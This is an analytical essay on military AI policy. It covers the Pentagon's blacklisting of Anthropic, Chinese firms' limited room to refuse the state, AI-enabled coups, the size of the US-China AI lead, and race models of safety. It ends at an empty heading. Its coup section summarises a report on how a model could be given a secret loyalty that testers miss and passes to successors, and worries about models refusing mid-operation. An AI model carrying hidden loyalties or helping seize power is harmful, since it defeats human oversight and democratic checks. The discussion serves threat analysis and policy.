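The Pentagon's best argument is that elected leaders should make military policy, and Americans elected Trump, not Amodei. If a supplier can forbid a lawful operation, a private company is making that policy, and the next company to do so may have worse judgment. In September 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service near Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and many people who sympathise with Anthropic were unhappy about that. Katsas wrote that balancing such risks is a job for the president and the secretary of war (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

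The Pentagon also made a practical argument, and the court's majority worried about the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models shutting down unexpectedly and causing operations to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). That would be a serious problem for a missile-defence crew with seconds to respond, for example.

But the evidence that Claude would do this is thin. In one of the refusals the government cited, staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic fixed the problem. In another incident, an Anthropic executive questioned the use of Claude in a military operation overseas, but Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government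 also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. That is possible, but any AI supplier could do the same, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it.

Michael gave a better example when he testified that Anthropic had offered to make exceptions to its two limits if officials phoned the company for permission in real time. If his account is accurate, the Pentagon was right to reject the offer, because no commander should have to call a company for permission in the middle of a battle.

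But the Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with the move. The designation went further and stopped other contractors from using Claude in their military work. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" because reviewing each use of Claude separately would have been slow and uncertain.

Some checks worked. Anthropic criticised the president, sued the government and obtained an order against a presidential directive within a month. It also prospered, with a reported valuation of more than $900 billion after the ban. But the Pentagon got most of what it wanted. Its new contracts must allow any lawful use, and within hours of the break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply the military.

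Neither court decided whether the military may use AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or to kill without a human decision, because the lawsuits were about how the government had treated a supplier. Lin's ruling protects a company that objects to these uses, but it doesn't stop the Pentagon from using another company's model for them.

### Congress

Congress could settle those questions by law. A Senate committee approved a draft defence bill in June that includes a provision from Senator Mark Kelly to keep authority over lethal force with people, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*. The provision would address weapons but not surveillance.

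The House passed its own version on 22 July, by 219 votes to 206. It would create a programme for reporting and fixing failures of military AI, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Democrats had blocked the Senate from opening debate on its bill on 14 July over the war with Iran and the size of the budget, so the rule on AI weapons stalled for reasons that had little to do with AI. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) still urged lawmakers to put strong guardrails in the final bill.

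A law would be a better check than Anthropic's contract. It would bind every supplier, and it would answer the Pentagon's complaint about unelected executives, since elected lawmakers would have set the limit. But Congress is slow, and the Pentagon took only a week to go from giving Anthropic an ultimatum to blacklisting it.

### What could a Chinese company refuse?

Chinese AI companies have also put limits on military use. DeepSeek released its early models under a licence that prohibited military use "in any way", though there is no sign that it ever tried to enforce this. In January 2025, it released its R1 model under a standard open-source licence without that clause. There is no sign that the government demanded the change, and DeepSeek had a good commercial reason for it, since a simpler licence attracts more users. The PLA now requests DeepSeek's models by name.

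In 2022 the robot maker Unitree and five Western companies publicly pledged not to put weapons on their robots. In May 2024 Chinese soldiers on exercise in Cambodia displayed a robot dog with a rifle on its back, which observers identified as a Unitree model. Unitree denied selling to the military. That may be true, since anyone can buy its robots, but the company had no obvious way to object to the military using them.

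Chinese law gives a company little room to refuse. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Companies in China can sue government agencies and sometimes win. But the law bars suits over acts of state in national defence, and the courts answer to the same party that commands the army.

Executives also know what happened to Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, after he criticised China's financial regulators in a speech in October 2020. Within days the authorities halted the stock-market listing of his company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, and he disappeared from public view for about three months. In April 2021 regulators fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, about $2.8 billion. A public refusal to supply the PLA would be far more provocative than Ma's complaint about banking rules.

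Chinese companies still have some independence from the state. In 2019 the *Financial Times* reported that Alibaba and Tencent were refusing to hand over customers' loan data to a credit-scoring company that the central bank supported. But they resisted quietly, and to protect a business asset. A similar refusal over military AI might never become public, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

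American law can be coercive too, as Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act showed. But Anthropic could contest the government's decision in public, and a judge could rule that the defence secretary had broken the law. No Chinese company has a comparable option. This is evidence that democracies have better checks, even though the American checks only partly worked.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

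Governments can also use AI on the people who might otherwise hold them to account. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and Yuchtman, 2023) studied whether facial recognition helps Chinese officials control protest. The study took 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports worldwide. It matched these with records of almost three million government purchases from 2013 to 2019. In the quarter after unrest in an area, local authorities bought significantly more facial-recognition AI and more of the high-resolution cameras that supply its images.

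It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest. Police buy cameras where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make cameras appear to cause protests. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which officials cannot control. Good weather increased unrest less in areas where the police had already bought a lot of facial recognition than in areas where they had bought little. This held when the economists allowed for other differences between areas, such as wealth.

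The AI companies that won these contracts also produced about 49% more software products over the following two years. The study suggests a loop in which protest leads the state to buy AI, the AI reduces protest, and the money and data help the companies build better AI.

The result has some weaknesses. GDELT depends on news coverage, so if censorship and cameras improved in the same places, some protests might have happened but gone unreported. The police may also have changed their tactics when they bought the software. The weather method shows that unrest fell, but not why. People may have stayed at home because they feared the cameras, or the police may have arrested the organisers.

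No comparable study shows what happens when a democracy buys the same software. The later trade study by Beraja and colleagues found that mature democracies did not import more Chinese surveillance AI after unrest. But a facial-recognition system built to find burglars can also find protesters, and countries differ in whether a court or an election can stop the police from using it that way.

### Soldiers who can refuse

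The oldest check on a ruler may be that he needs other people to carry out his orders. On 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some officers did not carry out orders to drag lawmakers out, and within hours 190 lawmakers got in and voted to end martial law. In August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed.

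*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research group Forethought, argues that AI could remove this check even in established democracies. Someone who wants to seize power today needs thousands of helpers, such as soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to keep the government running. Any of them can refuse, stall or warn a journalist. If AI systems do more of this work and always obey, the plotter needs to persuade fewer people, and with enough automation might not need to persuade anyone.

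The report describes several ways this could happen. A president could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. The head of an AI company, or a few of its engineers, could give a model a secret loyalty that testers would miss, then sell the model to the army. That loyalty could spread if the model helped train its successors. Or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself and use it to plan a takeover, hack its opponents and design new weapons.

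The report recommends that AI companies prohibit the use of their models for seizing power, check the models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest capabilities with several other institutions so that nobody has a monopoly. Governments should require military AI to follow the law and buy it from several independent suppliers. No single official should control a large share of it.

Anthropic has adopted part of this reasoning. In its published constitution for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, the company compares Claude to the soldiers and officials whose cooperation past power grabs have needed, and asks it to refuse such cooperation. Anthropic says some of its specialised models do not fully fit the constitution, so it is unclear how much of this applies to Claude Gov.

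### Objections to the coup argument

AI can help a coup plotter well before it can replace soldiers. If software can monitor every officer's messages for signs of disloyalty, those officers will find it much harder to organise a refusal. There is good reason to doubt a coup by robots in the next year or two, because software cannot occupy a parliament and even Ukraine, which has every reason to automate, still relies on human drone pilots.

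History is also somewhat reassuring. *Modernization: Theories and Facts* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. The United States is many times richer than that. However, those democracies all had armies made up of people, so their survival is weak evidence about countries whose armies need few soldiers.

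Human soldiers are also a less reliable check than the argument implies. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. He went to prison, and other officers led the army in. Soldiers also carry out most coups. Powell and Thyne (2011) counted 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, about half of which succeeded. An AI system that reliably followed the constitution might be safer than an ambitious general, but it is difficult to make a system that reliable and to decide who may change its instructions.

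The proposed safeguards also conflict with other goals. Sharing powerful AI with more institutions makes a monopoly less likely, but it gives thieves and terrorists more chances to obtain it. Aschenbrenner wanted to lock down American AI secrets to protect the lead, but a coup would be easiest to hide in a small, secretive project under presidential control.

In the Anthropic ruling, the D.C. Circuit's majority held that a company "manipulates" its model by training it to refuse tasks, whatever the company's motives. A defence secretary could use the same reasoning against a supplier that trains its model to refuse to help with a coup. The Pentagon should in theory have no complaint, because a coup is not a lawful use, but the order would come from officials who insisted that it was lawful, as Yoon did.

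The coup argument also gives some support to the Pentagon's fear of its suppliers. Michael worried that a private company could put hidden behaviour into military software, and a secret loyalty is one such behaviour. But a company planning to betray the government would probably sign whatever terms it was offered, so this is a reason to inspect every supplier's models, including those of companies that accept the Pentagon's terms.

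### Democracies can change

Poland shows how quickly a democracy can misuse surveillance technology and how it can recover. Its government bought Pegasus, Israeli spyware that can take over a phone. Pegasus gave officials the kind of access to private lives that AI surveillance would make much cheaper, though it is not itself AI. In 2019 someone used it to hack the phone of Krzysztof Brejza 33 times while he was running the opposition's election campaign, according to researchers at Citizen Lab in Toronto. The ruling party won that election but lost power after the next one, in 2023. The new justice minister then reported that the authorities had used Pegasus against 578 people between 2017 and 2022.

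Poland was a democracy throughout, and its voters eventually removed the government, but this took years, and the spying was an attack on the election itself. With AI, a government could have read the messages of the whole opposition rather than those of a few hundred people.

The argument for a lead should not assume that a democratic country will stay democratic. A country can become less democratic within a few years, and AI may be one of the causes. Surveillance systems also outlast the governments that buy them. If a careful government builds a national facial-recognition network, its successor inherits the network along with any legal limits the first government put in writing.

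The United States still has much stronger checks than China, which is some reason to prefer an American lead. But the checks that worked best in 2026 protected a company from its government. Limits on the government's own use of AI depend mostly on rules that a president or defence secretary can rewrite. If Congress wants an American lead to be safer than a Chinese one, it would do well to write some of those limits into law while the officials bound by them still need its votes.

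## How large is the American lead over China, and what is it made of?

Since 2023 the best Chinese AI models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The gap has ranged from four to 14 months. Other recent estimates put it between about four and ten months. Amodei would let democracies slow down only by the length of their lead, so the case for using it to slow down depends a good deal on which estimate is right.

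### Turning test scores into months

Epoch combines a model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The American lead can then be measured as the time since an American model first matched the best Chinese score. In July 2025, Alibaba released a Qwen model that scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in April, so China was about three months behind. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's big releases late that year scored slightly lower than Qwen, so by the start of December the gap had grown to seven and a half months. This measure of the lead grows by a day every day until a Chinese lab releases a higher-scoring model, and then it drops suddenly.

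The measured gap is also sensitive to small errors. If o3 had scored two points lower, which is within Epoch's margin of error, the first American model to reach Qwen's level would have been Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, and the July gap would have been less than two months.

Developers' own claims can make the gap look even shorter. Moonshot said its Kimi K3 was comparable to Claude Fable, and Anthropic had released Fable 5 only 37 days earlier, according to the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* But a joint US-British government assessment put K3 about six months behind in cyber capabilities, CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports.

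The choice of benchmark also matters. The Next Web (2026) reported that the gap had "collapsed to 2.7%", citing Stanford University's AI Index. That figure comes from Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Anthropic's best model was rated 1,503 and ByteDance's 1,464, so by the usual formula for such ratings, people would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The 2.7% is the difference divided by ByteDance's rating, and it means very little because the scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the gap would shrink to 1.6% without any model changing. An article in War on the Rocks nevertheless uses the 2.7% as evidence that American leadership has weakened.

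Chinese models also do better on tests whose questions are public. In *How far behind are open models?*, Håvard Tveit Ihle of the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on the public ones and eight to ten on the private ones. Tveit Ihle thinks Chinese labs may be teaching to the test, possibly unintentionally, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. An American government evaluation in May put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

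In cybersecurity, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap between leading open-weight models and the frontier at six to seven months as of October 2026, based on Zhipu's GLM-5.3. The British government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

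Many of these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The best open models are Chinese, but Chinese labs have begun to keep some of their strongest models closed. Epoch AI found that open models were four months behind closed ones on average in the first part of 2026. In September, Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, put the gap at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete (Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*).

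A four-month lead can mean a large gap in ability, because each month covers a bigger difference when progress speeds up. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that in late November the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. At the start of September, by Mozilla's account, the best open model was only three points behind the leader. Since then, Artificial Analysis has changed its tests, which put Chinese models slightly further behind, and American labs have released stronger models.

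These comparisons all leave out models that a lab has built but not released. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, adds two months for them, because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. That would make the average lead about nine months. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, put the lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). His range seems a fair summary of the evidence on general ability.

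### From 16 times the compute to 13 months

Chinese labs would be further behind if they could not train their models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. In December 2026 ChinaTalk used work by the Institute for Progress to estimate how much further. The top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, even counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, that should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute thinks distillation lets Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months, though the evidence, such as DeepSeek's experiments with its R1 model, is scarce. This leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to Epoch's average.

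A factor of sixteen is four doublings, so if every doubling is worth the same, each adds about three and a quarter months. Distillation is then worth two doublings. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* likewise compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

But there are several ways to count the American advantage in compute. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack 2026), from the research group Forethought, puts it at about nine to one between the two countries and about 3.5 to one between a leading lab in each. Just Security, a law and policy site, cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States 74% of the world's high-end AI compute and China 14%. The last column below converts each ratio into months, at three and a quarter months per doubling.

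| What is compared | Source | Ratio | Implied lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top labs in each country | ChinaTalk | 16 to 1 | 13 months |
| Whole countries, if the US tightens controls | Anthropic | 11 to 1 | 11 months |
| Whole countries | Parrack | 9 to 1 | 10 months |
| Shares of the world's high-end compute | Just Security | 5 to 1 | 8 months |
| One leading lab in each country | Parrack | 3.5 to 1 | 6 months |

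Parrack's ratio of nine to one is lower than the institute's 16 to one because it compares national totals, which include chips that no frontier lab can use, such as those used to recommend videos or run other companies' software. If both ratios are right, the top American labs control nearly twice as large a share of their country's compute as the top Chinese labs do of theirs.

The 3.5-to-one ratio fits ChinaTalk's estimate less well. It implies a lead of six months, roughly what Epoch observes, which leaves nothing for distillation to explain. This ratio may also be the fairer comparison, because a single lab trains each frontier model. But American labs learn from each other, and a country with several well-supplied labs has more chances of a breakthrough. The estimate for distillation therefore depends heavily on the choice of ratio.

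How much of a lead each doubling of compute gives is just as uncertain. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage in compute with a lead of one to two years. At that rate, 16 times the compute would give a lead of 14 to 29 months.

ChinaTalk's estimate also assumes that Chinese labs use compute no more efficiently than American ones. ChinaTalk argues that labs with more chips can run more experiments, and that Chinese methods for saving compute soon spread to American labs. That is reasonable, but DeepSeek has had a strong incentive to save compute, and even a twofold advantage in efficiency would account for half of what ChinaTalk attributes to distillation.

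So the close match between the predicted 6.5 months and Epoch's seven is weaker support than it looks. If unreleased models make the lead nine months, a 13-month prediction leaves only four months for distillation to account for.

Some Americans doubt that the lead will last because China has more electricity than the United States and plenty of engineers. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that neither makes much difference at the frontier in the near term. Cheap power helps run inefficient chips but does not replace the chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers working at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

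### Rented, smuggled and home-made chips

American rules have long stopped Nvidia from selling its best chips to China, but they let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with their training data on hard drives packed in suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months. They planned to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. The Institute for Progress estimates that rented compute makes up nearly a quarter of China's supply and smuggled chips another fifth, according to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*.

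Smuggled chips are harder to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a leading chip from 2022, into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's compute at the time. But enforcement can reduce smuggling. After the United States threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began to require export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%.

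On 19 November 2026, the United States restricted Chinese companies' renting of computing power. Suppliers now need a licence to provide chips for any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese companies more computing power than a set limit. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Frontier training clusters are far larger. Chips already installed abroad can fall under the rule if their use changes, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Companies that already rent out more than the limit have 90 days to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so the full effect won't be visible before February 2027.

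American policy on chip exports to China has been inconsistent. In January the government reopened a route for selling China the H200, a better chip than the H100, a decision that *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) describes as part of a set of "mixed signals". Beijing then told Chinese companies to hold off buying the H200, to protect China's chip industry.

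The rate of three and a quarter months per doubling also allows a rough estimate of what the new rule could achieve. Losing all its rented compute would set China back about six weeks, or just under three months if it lost the smuggled chips as well. The effect on the frontier could be larger, because labs rent abroad to get the best chips for training. The White House says that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

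Some effects have already appeared. Tencent's president has told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models will slow, and Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu have much smaller ones. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate that the gap could widen to nine months if the campaign against distillation also succeeds.

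China hopes eventually to make its own chips. The bank UBS expects domestic companies to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. But China could reach that share and still have too few processors. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites estimates that American companies will produce the equivalent of 6.9 million of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. China also struggles to make the fast memory these chips need. The Chinese company CXMT has started making HBM3, a type that South Korean companies began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its HBM3 output is usable.

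### Distillation and theft

To distil a rival's model, a lab sends it millions of prompts, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This saves money because American labs now spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that succeed. A lab that distils the resulting model can copy its solutions without running the failed attempts. In a test by DeepSeek, a small model's score on a mathematics exam rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after training on 800,000 examples from the company's strongest model, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

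Chinese labs do this on a large scale. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) described Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million interactions. By September, Anthropic had counted more than 180 million messages from five Chinese companies in five months, including 151 million from Alibaba.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and use software to spot suspicious requests. Anthropic also charges for requests Claude refuses. It says early evidence suggests these measures have cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%, but it expects distillers to find ways around them. Chinese resellers offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and answers as training data.

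Coding ability is especially hard to protect. A model that fixes software has to show the customer which files it edited and which tests it ran, even if its reasoning stays hidden. A Chinese lab can copy those steps and check automatically whether the code works. ChinaTalk finds that Chinese labs seem to have copied most in coding, which is also where they are closest to the Americans. That fits the view that distillation matters a lot, though labs everywhere have also worked hard on coding.

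Not everyone accepts that distillation is worth six months. Drawing on experience at the AI company Zyphra, Beren (2026) writes in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* that distilled data mostly gives a model a start, and that the big gains come from the reinforcement learning afterwards. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the impact "very mixed" for the campaigns Anthropic described. In testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan argued that distillation can improve a model only so far and that Chinese labs have made real innovations of their own.

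ByteDance may provide a useful test of how much distillation helps Chinese labs. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned its AI lab from distilling other companies' models, partly because he thinks copying can close a gap but will rarely let China overtake, according to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. If ByteDance now falls behind Chinese rivals that have fewer chips, distillation is probably helping them a great deal.

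Rivals could still keep up in other ways even if defences against distillation were perfect. Researchers change jobs and gossip, and sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to do it too. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, which a small academic team came close to reproducing within seven months despite limited public information.

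Theft of a model's weights would be much worse than distillation, because the thief gets the model itself rather than an imitation. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" as long as China could steal most of it overnight, and thinks the labs are not on course to keep out a determined state. A thief would still need chips to run the model. With a ninth of America's compute, China could run about a ninth as many copies, and it would have to work out for itself how to train the next model. Parrack therefore regards compute as the real American advantage.

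### Does a lead in models reach the battlefield?

Routine approval delays could use up most of the American lead before soldiers benefit from it. In the mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers, nobody reported getting security approval for a new system in less than six months. A PLA unit can download an open Chinese model the day it comes out. If the Chinese model is seven months behind and the American one waits six months for approval, the American soldier is only one month ahead. This example is pessimistic for the United States, since updating a model inside a system like Maven should be quicker than approving a new system, and the PLA has delays of its own.

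Drones depend even less on frontier models, and how many drones an army can replace often matters more than how capable each one is. In November 2025 the US Army secretary, Dan Driscoll, said the Army was acquiring about 50,000 drones a year. He estimated that Ukraine and Russia each made about four million a year and that China could probably make more than twice that. The Chinese company DJI dominates the world market for small civilian drones. In October 2024 China imposed sanctions on Skydio, America's largest drone maker, which then had to ration batteries to one per drone.

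Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting somewhat weaker models and putting them into robots, drones and missile-targeting systems sooner. On this view, China could win a war with a model two years behind if the better American one were "sitting in a data center". The strategy has some credibility because China's factories installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024. *Two Loops* (2026), from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, also warns that wide adoption and constant improvement may matter more than having the best model. But what a robot learns from factory work such as welding car doors is of little use for military tasks such as finding a camouflaged tank.

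The United States has better data and training than China for most military tasks. American forces have recordings from real operations and staff who have used Maven in a war, while the PLA has neither. Ukraine and Russia probably have better data on drone warfare than the United States or China.

China is therefore probably ahead in making drones and their parts, and may also get new models to ordinary units sooner. The United States leads in models, compute and combat experience. Which of these would matter most depends on the war. In a long fight over Taiwan, both sides could lose drones by the thousand, and the side that could replace them would have an advantage that benchmarks don't measure.

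The lead in models matters most directly in hacking, where it gives both attackers and defenders time. Anthropic says that with early access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A defender with a six-month lead can find a flaw before a rival's model can, but the fix also has to reach users. In October, Epoch's researchers gave the Chinese model GLM-5.3 a set of Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet gone out in an update. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for about $1,000 each.

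## When would a country in the lead choose safety over speed?

A lead of six to nine months would let the United States slow down for a while and still be ahead, but it might not want to. Researchers have built mathematical models of technology races to work out when a leader can afford to be careful. The models leave out most of politics, so they can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they are useful for finding out which facts matter. Surprisingly, a longer lead or better safety methods can make a disaster more likely in these models under certain conditions.

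### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

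A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival's AI works, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − D. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets 1 − e whenever the leader's AI works, or (1 − e)s on average. Overtaking therefore pays if

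s − D > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > D/e.

The leader chooses the most safety it can have without losing, which is D/e, or 1 if D/e is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula without showing the algebra. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) later rederived it in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* as a special case of a more general model. In their version, the follower's safety is exactly D below the leader's, so the follower would win if the leader took any more precaution.

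When enmity (e) is 1, a lead of 0.25 gives the leader a safety level of 0.25 and leaves a 75% risk of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.5 cuts the risk to 50%, and so does halving the enmity. Doing both removes the risk. A policy such as export controls would not reduce the risk if it lengthened the lead by a fifth but also raised enmity by a fifth.

The model expresses a lead, D, as a fraction of the delay that full precautions would cause. Epoch puts the average American lead at seven months. If full precautions would delay a project by a year, D is about 0.58, and the risk at maximum enmity is 42%. If they would delay it by two years, the risk rises to 71%. Nobody knows how long that delay would be, so these figures are only illustrations.

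### What the teams know, and how many there are

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams take more risks when they know more. The table uses their formulas for teams at maximum enmity, with capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| What each team knows | Risk with two teams | Risk with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
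| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell whether skipping precautions would win the race. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and a leader that sees a rival just behind has a reason to hurry. But when enmity is low and precautions slow teams down a lot, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

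More teams usually means more risk, because the gap between the top two tends to be smaller. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. Only weak teams then cut corners on safety, and a weak team rarely wins against many others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on human-level general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes can compete at the frontier, so the race has far fewer than 72 teams.

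### How much luck is involved

In the original model the highest score always wins, but real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues added "decisiveness", a measure of how reliably the better score wins. By their formula, a team whose score is 0.25 higher wins 62% of the time when decisiveness is 2 and 92% of the time when it is 10. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because when luck matters a lot, cutting corners gains little and both sides are careful.

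Decisiveness also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's capabilities. A follower that learns it is far behind may give up, while two rivals that learn they are close cut their precautions drastically. In the main simulation, making capabilities public was safer than keeping them private when decisiveness was below about 6, and riskier when it was higher.

The paper illustrates this with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans rushed to catch up. By 1961 they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The paper uses this case to illustrate its model, not to test it, and American politics would also explain much of the build-up. But the case is a reminder that a country reacts to the lead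 it thinks its rival has.

In 2023 the paper warned that hype about AI could increase the risk, and cited experts who thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has made a decisive race more plausible. Developers who are confident that more compute will produce a better model can also be fairly confident that moving faster will benefit them.

In the basic version of the model, only the winner can cause a disaster. In an extension that is particularly relevant to AI, the loser's tests are dangerous too, and both sides take fewer precautions because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. A Chinese lab that is seven months behind will probably build much the same system seven months later, and American caution in the meantime does not make that system safe.

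The paper also assumes, based on research into how democracies and autocracies treat casualties in war, that democracies mind disasters more. Under this assumption, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy, because the autocracy is cutting corners. The assumption may be wrong. Even if it is right, a democracy's good safety record in peacetime or against friendly competitors would be a poor guide to how it would behave in a race with China.

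### When a longer lead raises the risk

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a longer lead sometimes hurts, whereas in Armstrong's model it never does. In their model, two states learn about a technology over time. In each period, a state can deploy what it has, wait until it understands the technology better, or deploy a weaker version that it already understands fairly well.

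A follower that is hopelessly behind usually waits, because even deploying a risky system would not let it win. It is much more dangerous when it is only moderately behind, hates to lose and has technology that works reasonably well. It may then deploy a system it barely understands because that is its only chance of winning. If it caught up, it could get the same performance from a version it understood better, so a tie can be safer than a gap.

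Whether a gap or a tie is more dangerous depends roughly on enmity multiplied by how well the follower's inferior technology performs. When this product is high, the gap is more dangerous. When it is lower, the tie is more dangerous, because the follower holds back until it has caught up. When it is very low, nobody deploys anything risky. In this model, greater enmity either raises the risk or leaves it unchanged.

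China looks more like the capable follower than the hopeless one. Its best AI models are only months behind and are already good enough to build cyberattack tools. A somewhat longer American lead might make China more reckless, and only a much longer one might make it give up. The model can't be used to estimate how many months of lead would be dangerous, because it measures the gap in levels of knowledge.

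Some experimental evidence supports the idea that the side behind in a race takes more risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people playing a race game chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind or when their opponent had just chosen it, and less often when they were ahead. These patterns came from exploratory analyses, which are more likely to produce chance findings, and governments may behave differently from volunteers in a game. Still, fear of falling behind mattered more than the players' general taste for risk.

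### Safety methods that backfire

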